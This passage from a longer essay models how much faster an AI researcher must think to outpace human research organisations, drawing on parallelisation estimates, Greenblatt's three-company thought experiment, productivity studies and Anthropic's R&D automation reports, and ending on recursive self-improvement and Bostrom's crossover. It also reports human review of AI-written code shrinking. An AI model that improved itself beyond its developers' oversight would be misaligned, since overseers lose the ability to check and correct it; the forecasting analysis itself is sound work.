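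Some steps in a project also have to happen one after another. If they make up a fifth of the project, no number of extra people can make it more than five times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to staff instead of speed, and it is the best argument for the fourth premise. A faster mind can shorten a chain of reasoning, which extra colleagues cannot, but neither helps much when the steps are experiments.

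The evidence on the size of λ is rough. The economist Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates of how strongly patents respond to research spending ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Doubling the spending would bring about 7% more patents at the low end of that range and about 50% more at the high end. These are imperfect estimates of λ because research spending pays for equipment as well as people, patents vary enormously in value, and companies may learn things they never patent. Economists who model long-run growth often assume a value for λ, and many choose 1 for simplicity.

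Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, which would give an estimate of λ for a particular laboratory. An answer of 40% more would put λ at about 0.5. But if the new researchers had to share the existing computers, the answer would also reflect the shortage of computing power, and the estimate would be too low.

A low λ is easy to confuse with the separate problem that discoveries get harder over time. A participant in the forum discussion cites Charles Murray's finding that scientific achievement, adjusted for population growth, has declined since about the 1890s. The decline could mean that today's many researchers get in one another's way, which would be a low λ, or that their predecessors made the easy discoveries. Only the first explanation would give a fast mind an advantage over a large organisation, because both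 would face the harder problems.

The right value of λ depends on the kind of work. It should be close to 1 for testing a thousand unrelated chemicals and close to 0 for a proof in which every step depends on the last. It could also be different for copies of an AI than for people. Copies could pass on what they know more easily than people can, which would raise λ, but they would be more likely to have the same ideas, which would lower it.

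### How many people are on the other side?

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, according to press reports of a letter that nearly all of them signed during a dispute with the board. It has grown a great deal since, and many of its employees work in sales, law or administration rather than research. A reasonable rough estimate for a frontier AI company is therefore 1,000 researchers.

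*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a rough idea of the size of the field. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. They were about 15% of those invited, which implies around 18,500 invitations. That figure leaves out people who publish elsewhere or whose employers keep results secret. It also includes students who contributed to a single paper, so the number of experienced researchers at those venues is smaller.

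UNESCO's 2021 science report counts about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers across all subjects in 2018. This is nearly 9,000 times the size of the 1,000-person laboratory.

Few researchers work on the same problem. An open question in number theory might have only a dozen specialists working on it worldwide, and a fast mathematician would only have to outpace that dozen, who can also draw on everyone else's work.

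## How much faster it would have to be

To match a dozen specialists, one fast mathematician who is no better than they are would have to think about 3.5 times as fast as a person. This assumes that a group's effort grows with the square root of its size and that nobody has to wait for anything. The general calculation sets the output of n copies equal to the output of N people:

q × s × n^λ = N^λ

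Ability (q) and speed (s) count in full, while numbers on both sides count only to the power λ, the parallelisation exponent. Solving for s gives the *break-even speed*, at which the system exactly matches the organisation:

s = (N/n)^λ / q

The table applies this formula to a single copy of average ability (n = 1 and q = 1). Its figures follow from these assumptions and are not measurements or published estimates.

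| People in the organisation (N) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 63 | 332 | 4,000 |
| 10 million | 130 | 3,200 | 79,000 | 10 million |

The 4,000 stand for a frontier AI company after a few more years of rapid hiring, and the 10 million is UNESCO's count of the world's researchers, rounded up.

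The value of λ matters more than the size of the organisation. At λ = 0.5, a company that grows from 1,000 researchers to 4,000 becomes only twice as hard to match. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 makes a company of 4,000 researchers 28 times as hard to match. The evidence on λ is too rough to rule out either value.

A language model that reasons at ten times human speed would match the laboratory of 1,000 if λ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. The table assumes that the system works the same hours as people. A system that never stops would work about 4.2 times as many hours, so to match 4,000 people at λ = 0.5 it would need to run at 15 times human speed instead of 63. Hanson thinks brain emulations could run at a million times human speed, which would be enough for every case in the table except 10 million people at λ = 1.

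### Waiting sets a ceiling

If part of the work is waiting, the overall speed-up has to take the place of s. Call the speed-up the system needs R. Rearranging the formula for the overall speed-up, 1/(w + (1 − w)/s), gives the speed factor that achieves it:

s = (1 − w) / (1/R − w)

As the waiting share w approaches 1/R, the required speed s grows without limit. For a single average copy against 4,000 people at λ = 0.5, R is 63. If w is 1%, the copy needs s = 170 instead of 63. At 1.5% it needs about 1,200, and above 1.6% no speed is enough.

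A waiting share of 1.6% is about six days a year. The programmer of scientific simulations who first guessed 1% and then settled on 10% would be far over the limit. On these assumptions, one fast mind of average ability could outpace a large organisation in pure mathematics but in almost no other field. The limit falls as λ rises, from 8.3% at λ = 0.3 to 0.3% at λ = 0.7.

More ability or more copies make the task much easier, because they reduce the speed-up that has to come from faster thinking.

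| System facing 4,000 people (λ = 0.5) | Speed-up needed (R) | s needed at w = 1% | s needed at w = 5% | s needed at w = 10% | Highest possible w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, q = 1 | 63 | 170 | impossible | impossible | 1.6% |
| One copy, q = 5 | 12.6 | 14 | 33 | impossible | 7.9% |
| 100 copies, q = 1 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15 | 16% |
| 100 copies, q = 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 79% |

### Why copies change the answer most

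Doubling a system's speed doubles its output when there is no waiting, while doubling the number of copies at λ = 0.5 raises output by only 41%. The number of copies still changes the answer most, because the owner can add so many. Hardware limits the speed s, and q is assumed not to exceed the best human's, but going from one copy to several thousand only requires more chips.

The same penalty for size also applies to the organisation. When n equals N, they cancel out of the formula, and 4,000 copies of average ability match 4,000 people at ordinary human speed whatever λ is. If the copies have q = 5, they match the people at a fifth of human speed.

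Running more copies reduces the required speed most when a single copy would have to be fastest. A hundred copies cut the required speed from 4,000 to 40 at λ = 1, but only from 12 to 3 at λ = 0.3.

Suppose that waiting takes up 30% of the work and the system runs at s = 50. Each copy then works only 3.2 times as fast overall. Matching 4,000 people at λ = 0.5 would take about 390 copies of average ability, or 16 copies with q = 5. Making each copy five times as able cuts the number needed by a factor of 25, because a group's output grows only with the square root of its size. A few dozen fast von Neumanns, but not one alone, could therefore outpace a large company even in a field with a fair amount of waiting.

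This depends on extra copies helping as much as extra people do. If the copies tend to have the same ideas, their λ might be 0.3 while the organisation's is 0.5. Matching the organisation would then take about a million copies of average ability working at human speed, instead of 4,000.

### What the formula simplifies

Some of the simplifications favour the machine and others favour the organisation:

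- *The organisation waits too.* The ceiling of 1.6% assumes that 4,000 people can run many experiments side by side while the fast mind works through one project at a time. If everyone is working on a single chain of experiments, extra staff can't shorten the waits either. The break-even speed is then 63 at any waiting share, but the prize for going faster is small. With 10% waiting, the organisation finishes 8.8 times sooner than one person would, and an infinitely fast mind finishes 10 times sooner.
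- *The organisation has top people too.* The formula treats it as 4,000 average researchers. If exceptional ability is worth only 2.5 against a real laboratory, one copy needs s = 25 without any waiting, rather than the 12.6 that goes with q = 5.
- *Ability may not improve the experiments.* The table assumes that a researcher with q = 5 also learns five times as much from each experiment. If ability only makes the thinking more productive, a single copy with q = 5 needs s = 34 at w = 1%, and the ceiling stays at 1.6%.
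- *Copies need equipment.* A hundred copies count as a hundred researchers only if each has its own instruments or computers. If they have to share one machine, they will spend much of their time in a queue.
- *λ may change.* Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a forecast may also need an estimate of the returns to making AI research easier to divide. A system that found better ways to divide its work would need less speed.

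The equipment problem is especially serious in AI research, where both sides need enormous numbers of chips. A thought experiment about three companies deals with it by giving each the same total computing power.

### Three companies with the same computing power

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland, proposed judging a faster workforce by first imagining a slower one. They describe the following companies, using the H100, an AI chip, as a unit.

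| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier AI company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

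NormalCorp is a plausible future AI company. It has a core of around 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the world's best thousand, but most of its employees are ordinary technology workers. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over all the research. Its 50 years are subjective, so in calendar time its 200,000 AI researchers work for one year at s = 50. They share 10 million chips, or 50 each, but because they work 50 times as fast, each has the equivalent of one chip, compared with 2,500 for a NormalCorp employee.

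Greenblatt's factor of 50 already includes a factor of three for working around the clock, as well as gains from better coordination and from using weaker models for easy steps. The thinking itself would therefore run at less than 17 times human speed, which language models could reach according to the hardware calculations. Greenblatt assumes that running the AI researchers takes a fifth of the computing power, leaving the rest for experiments.

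The argument runs as follows:

1. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and no one above the median. It should achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to make the same progress.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in kind. Time again grows by a factor of 50, staff grows by even more, and their quality rises.
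3. So AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

Someone who expects the automated company to be only slightly faster has to explain why gaining speed and staff would help so much less than losing them would hurt. Aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, and whose best AI researchers are only as good as a human company's median, could propose the same thought experiment with an ordinary human company as the fast one. They would be wrong to conclude that the extra speed was nearly worthless. Human researchers who reach the same conclusion need some evidence that they, unlike the aliens, are close to a limit.

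This is a good argument against assuming a limit at exactly the present level of human ability, but it isn't evidence for the specific figure of 20, which comes from Greenblatt's intuition about a hypothetical company.

### Why going up may differ from going down

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several ways the two steps could differ. Extra staff probably help less the more there already are, so the thought experiment increases the staff by a factor of 50 but cuts it only fivefold. This amounts to assuming λ = 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and λ = 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each change has about a threefold effect.

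The week is a bigger problem because people need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so they may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if this distracts the reader. He adds that 50 years might allow more than 50 times as much work as one year, but he expects this effect to be smaller.

The change in staff quality isn't symmetric either. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and raises everyone else to their level. If a laboratory depends on a few excellent people, losing them hurts it more than adding thousands like them helps.

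NormalCorp may also have found the right balance between paying staff and buying chips, in which case much better labour might add little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows little more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much in AI research. Computing power for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and adding more has remained useful throughout. They also point out that AI companies can't just pay for much faster or much better employees, so the present quality of labour isn't the result of a careful balance.

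### Too many chips, too few large experiments

One reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asked what SlowCorp would do with 625,000 chips per researcher. SlowCorp couldn't train an ordinary large model, because training takes longer than the week it has. AI companies have developed their methods for roughly the present ratio of people to chips, and they had years to adapt as that ratio changed. A company that suddenly had SlowCorp's ratio would mostly struggle.

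The reader therefore thought SlowCorp would fail partly because it lacks the time and talent that AutomatedCorp has in abundance, and partly because its methods are unsuitable. The second cause is no reason to expect AutomatedCorp to be faster, since its own methods would also be unsuitable at first and would slow it down. A fair comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world that had always had slow workers and plentiful chips. Such a company might train huge models in a day and leave much more of the search for good settings to computers. The reader expected this company to be slower than a real AI company but had no idea by how much.

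This objection weakens the inference more than any of the asymmetries that Greenblatt and Lifland raise. If bad methods slowed SlowCorp by a factor of about three, and the lack of time and talent slowed it by another factor of about three, together they would explain its tenfold slowdown. Only the second factor would carry over to AutomatedCorp, before allowing for its larger increase in staff. Bad methods would probably not hold AutomatedCorp back for long, because it would have 50 subjective years to fix them.

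Another commenter objected to the evidence from AlexNet. Some sceptics hold that large experiments are the bottleneck, and the number of those has not grown by anywhere near seven orders of magnitude. If the sceptics are right, the history doesn't show that researchers can cope with a drastic change in the resource that limits progress.

Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. Its final training run might then be about 1,000 times smaller. He equated this loss with a little over four years of progress in AI software, and thought it worth accepting if research then went much faster. The commenter found the strategy plausible but asked whether anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Such a model may be too weak for the experiment to show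 anything.

The evidence on whether AI research needs large experiments is mixed. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so AI companies test them again at larger sizes before relying on them. But companies still use designs first developed on models that were tiny by current standards, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI research probably does need large experiments, but not always, and some kinds of research would need them far more than others.

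The argument had already been tested in an exchange under Forethought's note on computing bottlenecks, using an earlier version of the aliens who thought ten times more slowly than people. The note's author suggested that slow aliens with plenty of chips would have no use for more, because they couldn't write enough experiments to fill the ones they had. Human researchers constantly ask for more chips, so on this view computing power must already be limiting them. The author nevertheless thought the aliens were probably the strongest argument against a fixed limit from large experiments, since even they could use spare chips for automated searches.

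The demand for chips shows that people are not in the aliens' position, but not how much 50 times the thinking would add, because a company can be short of both chips and good ideas.

Other readers questioned how much the extra researchers would help. One wrote that a thousand research groups working in parallel might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over, and that deciding which group should do what might take ever more effort. That reader thought a tenfold gain more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that at λ = 0.4, which he called about the harshest penalty he had heard of, 50 times as many workers would still be worth about as much as a fivefold increase in speed. The original post had assumed an even harsher 0.3. Jonathan Mann, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, accepted much of the symmetry argument but expected strongly diminishing returns, because discovery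 often depends on a new concept that a larger team can't easily produce. His argument is stronger against AutomatedCorp's headcount than against its 50 years, because the extra time would also give each researcher longer to find the concept.

### Why 160 becomes 20

The break-even formula gives a much higher figure than Greenblatt's. With 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff at λ = 0.3, AutomatedCorp does this much more effective thinking than NormalCorp:

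50 × 50^0.3 ≈ 160

The result doesn't include any gain in ability. If better researchers add a factor of 2.5, it rises to 400. For a slowdown, the formula predicts that SlowCorp would achieve in its week what NormalCorp achieves in about two and a half days, without counting the loss of its best people.

The gap exists mainly because the formula measures thinking, while Greenblatt's 20 measures progress with a fixed amount of computing power. The economists' formula for combining thinking and computing power converts the first measure into the second. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, progress grows with the square root of thinking, and the square root of 400 is 20. Greenblatt didn't derive his guess this way, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that 160 and 20 are compatible.

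Lower elasticities give much smaller gains. At 0.83, the bottom of Forethought's likely range, 400 times as much thinking makes progress 8.6 times faster. At about 0.7, the value that Epoch AI's sceptics take from American manufacturing, it makes progress 4.5 times faster. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are too far apart to narrow the answer much. With equal weights, their elasticity of 2.58 implies that progress would be about 130 times faster, while their estimate near zero implies no speedup.

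Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the gap step by step for their superhuman AI researchers, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers:

| Change | Effect on the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | × 7 |
| The workforce becomes 30 times larger | × 3 |
| Everyone becomes as good as the best researcher | × 2.5 |
| The researchers become too much alike | × 0.25 to 0.95 |
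| Total | about 26 |

The first row accounts for most of the difference from the break-even formula. When people work 30 times faster with the same chips, each has a thirtieth as much computing power per subjective year. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of the usual pace, and estimated 22% for a researcher with a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives an overall speedup of roughly 7 times.

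The 40% figure has a weak basis. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it to 40% because frontier AI research needs more computing power than safety research does. If the true figure were 60%, working 30 times faster would be worth about 14 rather than 7.

Greenblatt's guess is still rather cautious by this method. Applying the same 40% to a speed of 50 gives a gain of about 10. Multiplying by 3.2 for the extra staff and 2.5 for their ability brings it to 85. Unlike Kokotajlo and Lifland, Greenblatt assumes the AI researchers are varied enough, so a lack of diversity can't explain the remaining fourfold gap between this figure and his guess. The gap probably reflects a general distrust of multiplying so many favourable factors.

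A March 2024 survey gives some support for that distrust. Five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster, and estimated the gain in overall AI progress. For this scenario, the break-even formula at λ = 0.3 gives a gain of 83. The employees' answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and were typically about 5. About half of overall AI progress comes from larger training runs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical answer to about 10 for software alone.

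The same employees also estimated several of the gains separately, such as those from finding errors before an experiment starts or from running smaller experiments. Multiplied together, these estimates came to about 14, nearly three times the direct estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own most detailed breakdown similarly gave a progress multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high in favour of 25. People may overlook how much the separate gains overlap, or they may find a large total hard to believe when they see it all at once, and five respondents are too few to tell which.

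A later forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts smaller speed-ups before AI does all the research. AutomatedCorp is past that stage, so the smaller speed-ups don't directly lower the estimate of 20.

The shortage of chips also raises the break-even speed for a single fast researcher. If ten times the speed yields only four times the progress, as the 40% implies, one copy of average ability with an ordinary employee's share of the chips needs s of about 1,000 to match NormalCorp's 4,000 staff at λ = 0.5, rather than the 63 given by the simple formula. One copy with q = 5 needs about 70, and a hundred average copies need about 20. These figures extrapolate far beyond a poll of six people, but they suggest that 63 is far too low for AI research.

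## Whether faster work has produced faster progress

The multipliers of 5, 20 and 25 are forecasts or guesses. Since 2025, companies and economists have measured how much AI really speeds up programming and research. Their figures range from less than 2 to 52, largely because they measure different things:

- *Speed on a single task* is how many times sooner someone finishes one piece of work with AI than without it.
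- *Output per worker* is how much finished work each person delivers in a month or a year.
- The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster than before a whole laboratory or field advances per calendar year.

A large speedup on one task can produce only a small speedup for the whole laboratory. Suppose an engineer spends 20% of the week writing code, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The engineer's output rises by 22%. If the laboratory also spends half its time waiting for experiments, it advances only 10% faster.

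### Single tasks

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

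The factor of 52 is how much faster the code ran. Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude took to achieve this, so we can't calculate s from the exercise. If Claude needed half an hour to make the code 4 times faster, s would be between 8 and 16, but if it needed eight hours, s would be at most 1. The gain also depends on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating the gain as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains the company's largest models. The exercise is better evidence of rising ability, because every model gets the same task.

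One debugging job gives a rough idea of working speed. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic equates this with two to three days of normal work, which is a speed-up of 8 to 12 times, assuming eight-hour days. Anthropic chose to publish this single success, so the typical speed-up is probably lower.

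Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open research problem of getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one reliably. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of agent time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the laboratory gained much less than one would expect from the score.

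### Output per worker

Software companies often count *pull requests*, sets of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

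Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

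The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But these figures don't measure the value of the new code. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, because its developers could spend without limit on the tools. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

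*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when hidden AI use was less likely. The table gives its estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

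| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step from writing code to releasing it. The figure for releases is less certain than the others because it covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

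Anthropic's own engineers report bigger gains. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

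### Whole laboratories

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The company's criterion is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, and in September it still found none. So in 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging 8 times as much code as in 2024, and its research staff estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold, but the company judged that AI had less than doubled its pace of progress.

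Judgements about a whole laboratory have often rested on little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide that its best model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. By then, the model scored too high on most of the company's automated tests for them to be very useful.

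In September 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

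Anthropic used its own models to rate its AI R&D work from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely connected to how fast the work goes. If the 26% used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, then by Amdahl's law the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast, which is plausible given how much of it involves AI.

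Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If each had been as good as an average researcher and worked at human speed, the break-even formula with λ = 0.5 would put their output at 5.5 times that of a laboratory of 1,000 people. Anthropic had not found even a doubling. Either most of these agents contributed much less than a researcher, or something other than the supply of workers was limiting the research.

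Outsiders have mostly been sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he sees no sign that progress has accelerated, and he reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing that AI can still automate only short parts of the research process. That limit counts strongly against a multiplier of 20 but is compatible with one of 1.5 or 2, because people can connect the short parts themselves.

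### Signs of acceleration

Several findings count against Naam's second observation. The earliest dates from April 2026, five months before his post. The Epoch Capabilities Index, one measure of progress, combines many tests into a single score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the score on Anthropic's internal version rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times.

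The essay gives two reasons for caution. Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case the jump came from extra computing power and might not last. Anthropic may pay more attention to the tests in its own index. When Naam converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale, the jump looked less impressive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell.

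METR later examined Anthropic's unpublished data. In a report quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a whole laboratory, but it relies on Anthropic's own index, and outsiders can't check the data.

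In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, infers that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But that definition requires AI to be the cause of the increase. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level. The progress multiplier is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The multiplier could be somewhat higher, because the comparison should be with a laboratory that has no AI, and Anthropic's staff were already using it in 2025.

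Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting to noisy observations. A few months of faster progress at one company could still be temporary.

### Why the gains shrink

Much of the time saved in writing code is lost when people have to check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company turned to automated review, whose coverage rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance.

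A laboratory can remove this bottleneck by having people check less of the work, as long as the unchecked part is good enough. The company's developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, but faults that take months to appear would not show up in the data. AI developers seem to face the same choice. In the public AI projects of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that AI had helped to write. This gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between contributors, so AI may not have caused it.

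Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which suggests that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If the two had equal weights, even unlimited AI output at one stage of production would increase the finished product by only 26%. The real weights differ, and newer tools also help with later stages, so 26% isn't a limit for the whole software industry.

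In AI research, the shortage of computing power reduces the gain further. If Anthropic's researchers really produce 4 times as much, the economists' formula, with equal weights and a fixed supply of chips, gives progress 2.0 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5. Both results are close to the multiplier the company has found, which is somewhat below 2, so that multiplier and the fourfold rise in output can both be right.

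Some of the extra output is also worth less than the work people did before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them without Claude, so counting them as four years of progress would be a mistake.

Choosing what to do next is still partly a human job. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and an AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that let Claude make all these choices would avoid some bad decisions but lose many good ones. Anthropic's staff also have far more ideas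 than they can pursue, so more ideas would add little.

### Could progress simply be late?

The results may take time to appear. He and colleagues compare their company to firms that bought computers between the 1970s and the 1990s and benefited only after they reorganised their work. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and had doubled after nine months of use. He and colleagues link most of the gain to accumulated use, though they can't separate it from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better AI, because they found that the gains of early Claude Code users followed the release of new models.

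Progress can lag behind output for as long as output keeps growing. Suppose output per worker doubles every six months and the rate of progress follows six months behind. When output reaches 4 times its starting level, progress is only 2 times as fast as it was at the start, even though nothing in this example permanently limits it. The gap is similar to the one at Anthropic.

The autocomplete tool that Demirer and colleagues studied is a better test because its underlying model stayed the same from mid-2022 until February 2023. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adopting it, developers were making 36% more commits. Demirer and colleagues compare this with gains of 228% in lines of code and only 10% in releases. Most small projects would have had time to turn the extra commits into releases, though a large one might not. This suggests that bottlenecks explain most of the gap in ordinary software.

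It is still unclear whether faster work has produced faster progress at AI laboratories. Training and testing a new model takes months, so research that AI sped up in March might not affect a laboratory's best model until the autumn. Anthropic's change from less than a doubling in August to a possible doubling in November fits such a delay, but it also fits a steady improvement in the AI that does the work. The two explanations would be easier to distinguish if output per worker stopped rising for a while, because delayed progress would keep accelerating for several months.

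### What a multiplier of 20 would look like

Before Mythos Preview, a gain of 8 points on Anthropic's index took about six months. If half of that gain came from larger training runs and half from better AI software, and only the software improved 20 times faster, the same gain would take about 17 days. A laboratory approaching the multiplier Greenblatt guessed for the automated company would have to keep up a similar pace across several models, on tests that outsiders control.

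The human share of the work would also have to become very small. For progress to be 20 times faster, steps that have not sped up, including reviews and decisions, can account for at most 5% of the original time. Most of the laboratory's work would probably have to be at AL5, and Anthropic has so far placed none of its work at that level. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies report how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour, which would make this change easier to see.

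A laboratory could measure the multiplier more directly by adapting the randomized trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose. It would randomly choose which teams get AI and give every team the same computing power. At a multiplier of 20, the teams with AI would finish a typical one-year project in less than three weeks.

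## Whether self-improvement would compound the advantage

A laboratory that AI makes 20 times faster could stay at that pace, slow down as discoveries become harder, or keep accelerating. According to the argument's fifth premise, it would keep accelerating, because the AI could use its discoveries to make itself faster or more able, or to run more copies of itself. The premise also affects how good the system has to be at the start, because a system that can improve itself might begin below the break-even speed and later pass it.

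### From break-even to crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines *crossover* as the point beyond which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work rather than its developers'. He defines the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving the system divided by its *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. After crossover, each improvement adds to that effort, so the rate rises unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

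If a laboratory's staff and its AI both work on improving the AI, and their contributions add up, the AI reaches crossover and break-even with that laboratory at the same time. Both happen when its research output exceeds the staff's, because it then supplies more than half of the improvement.

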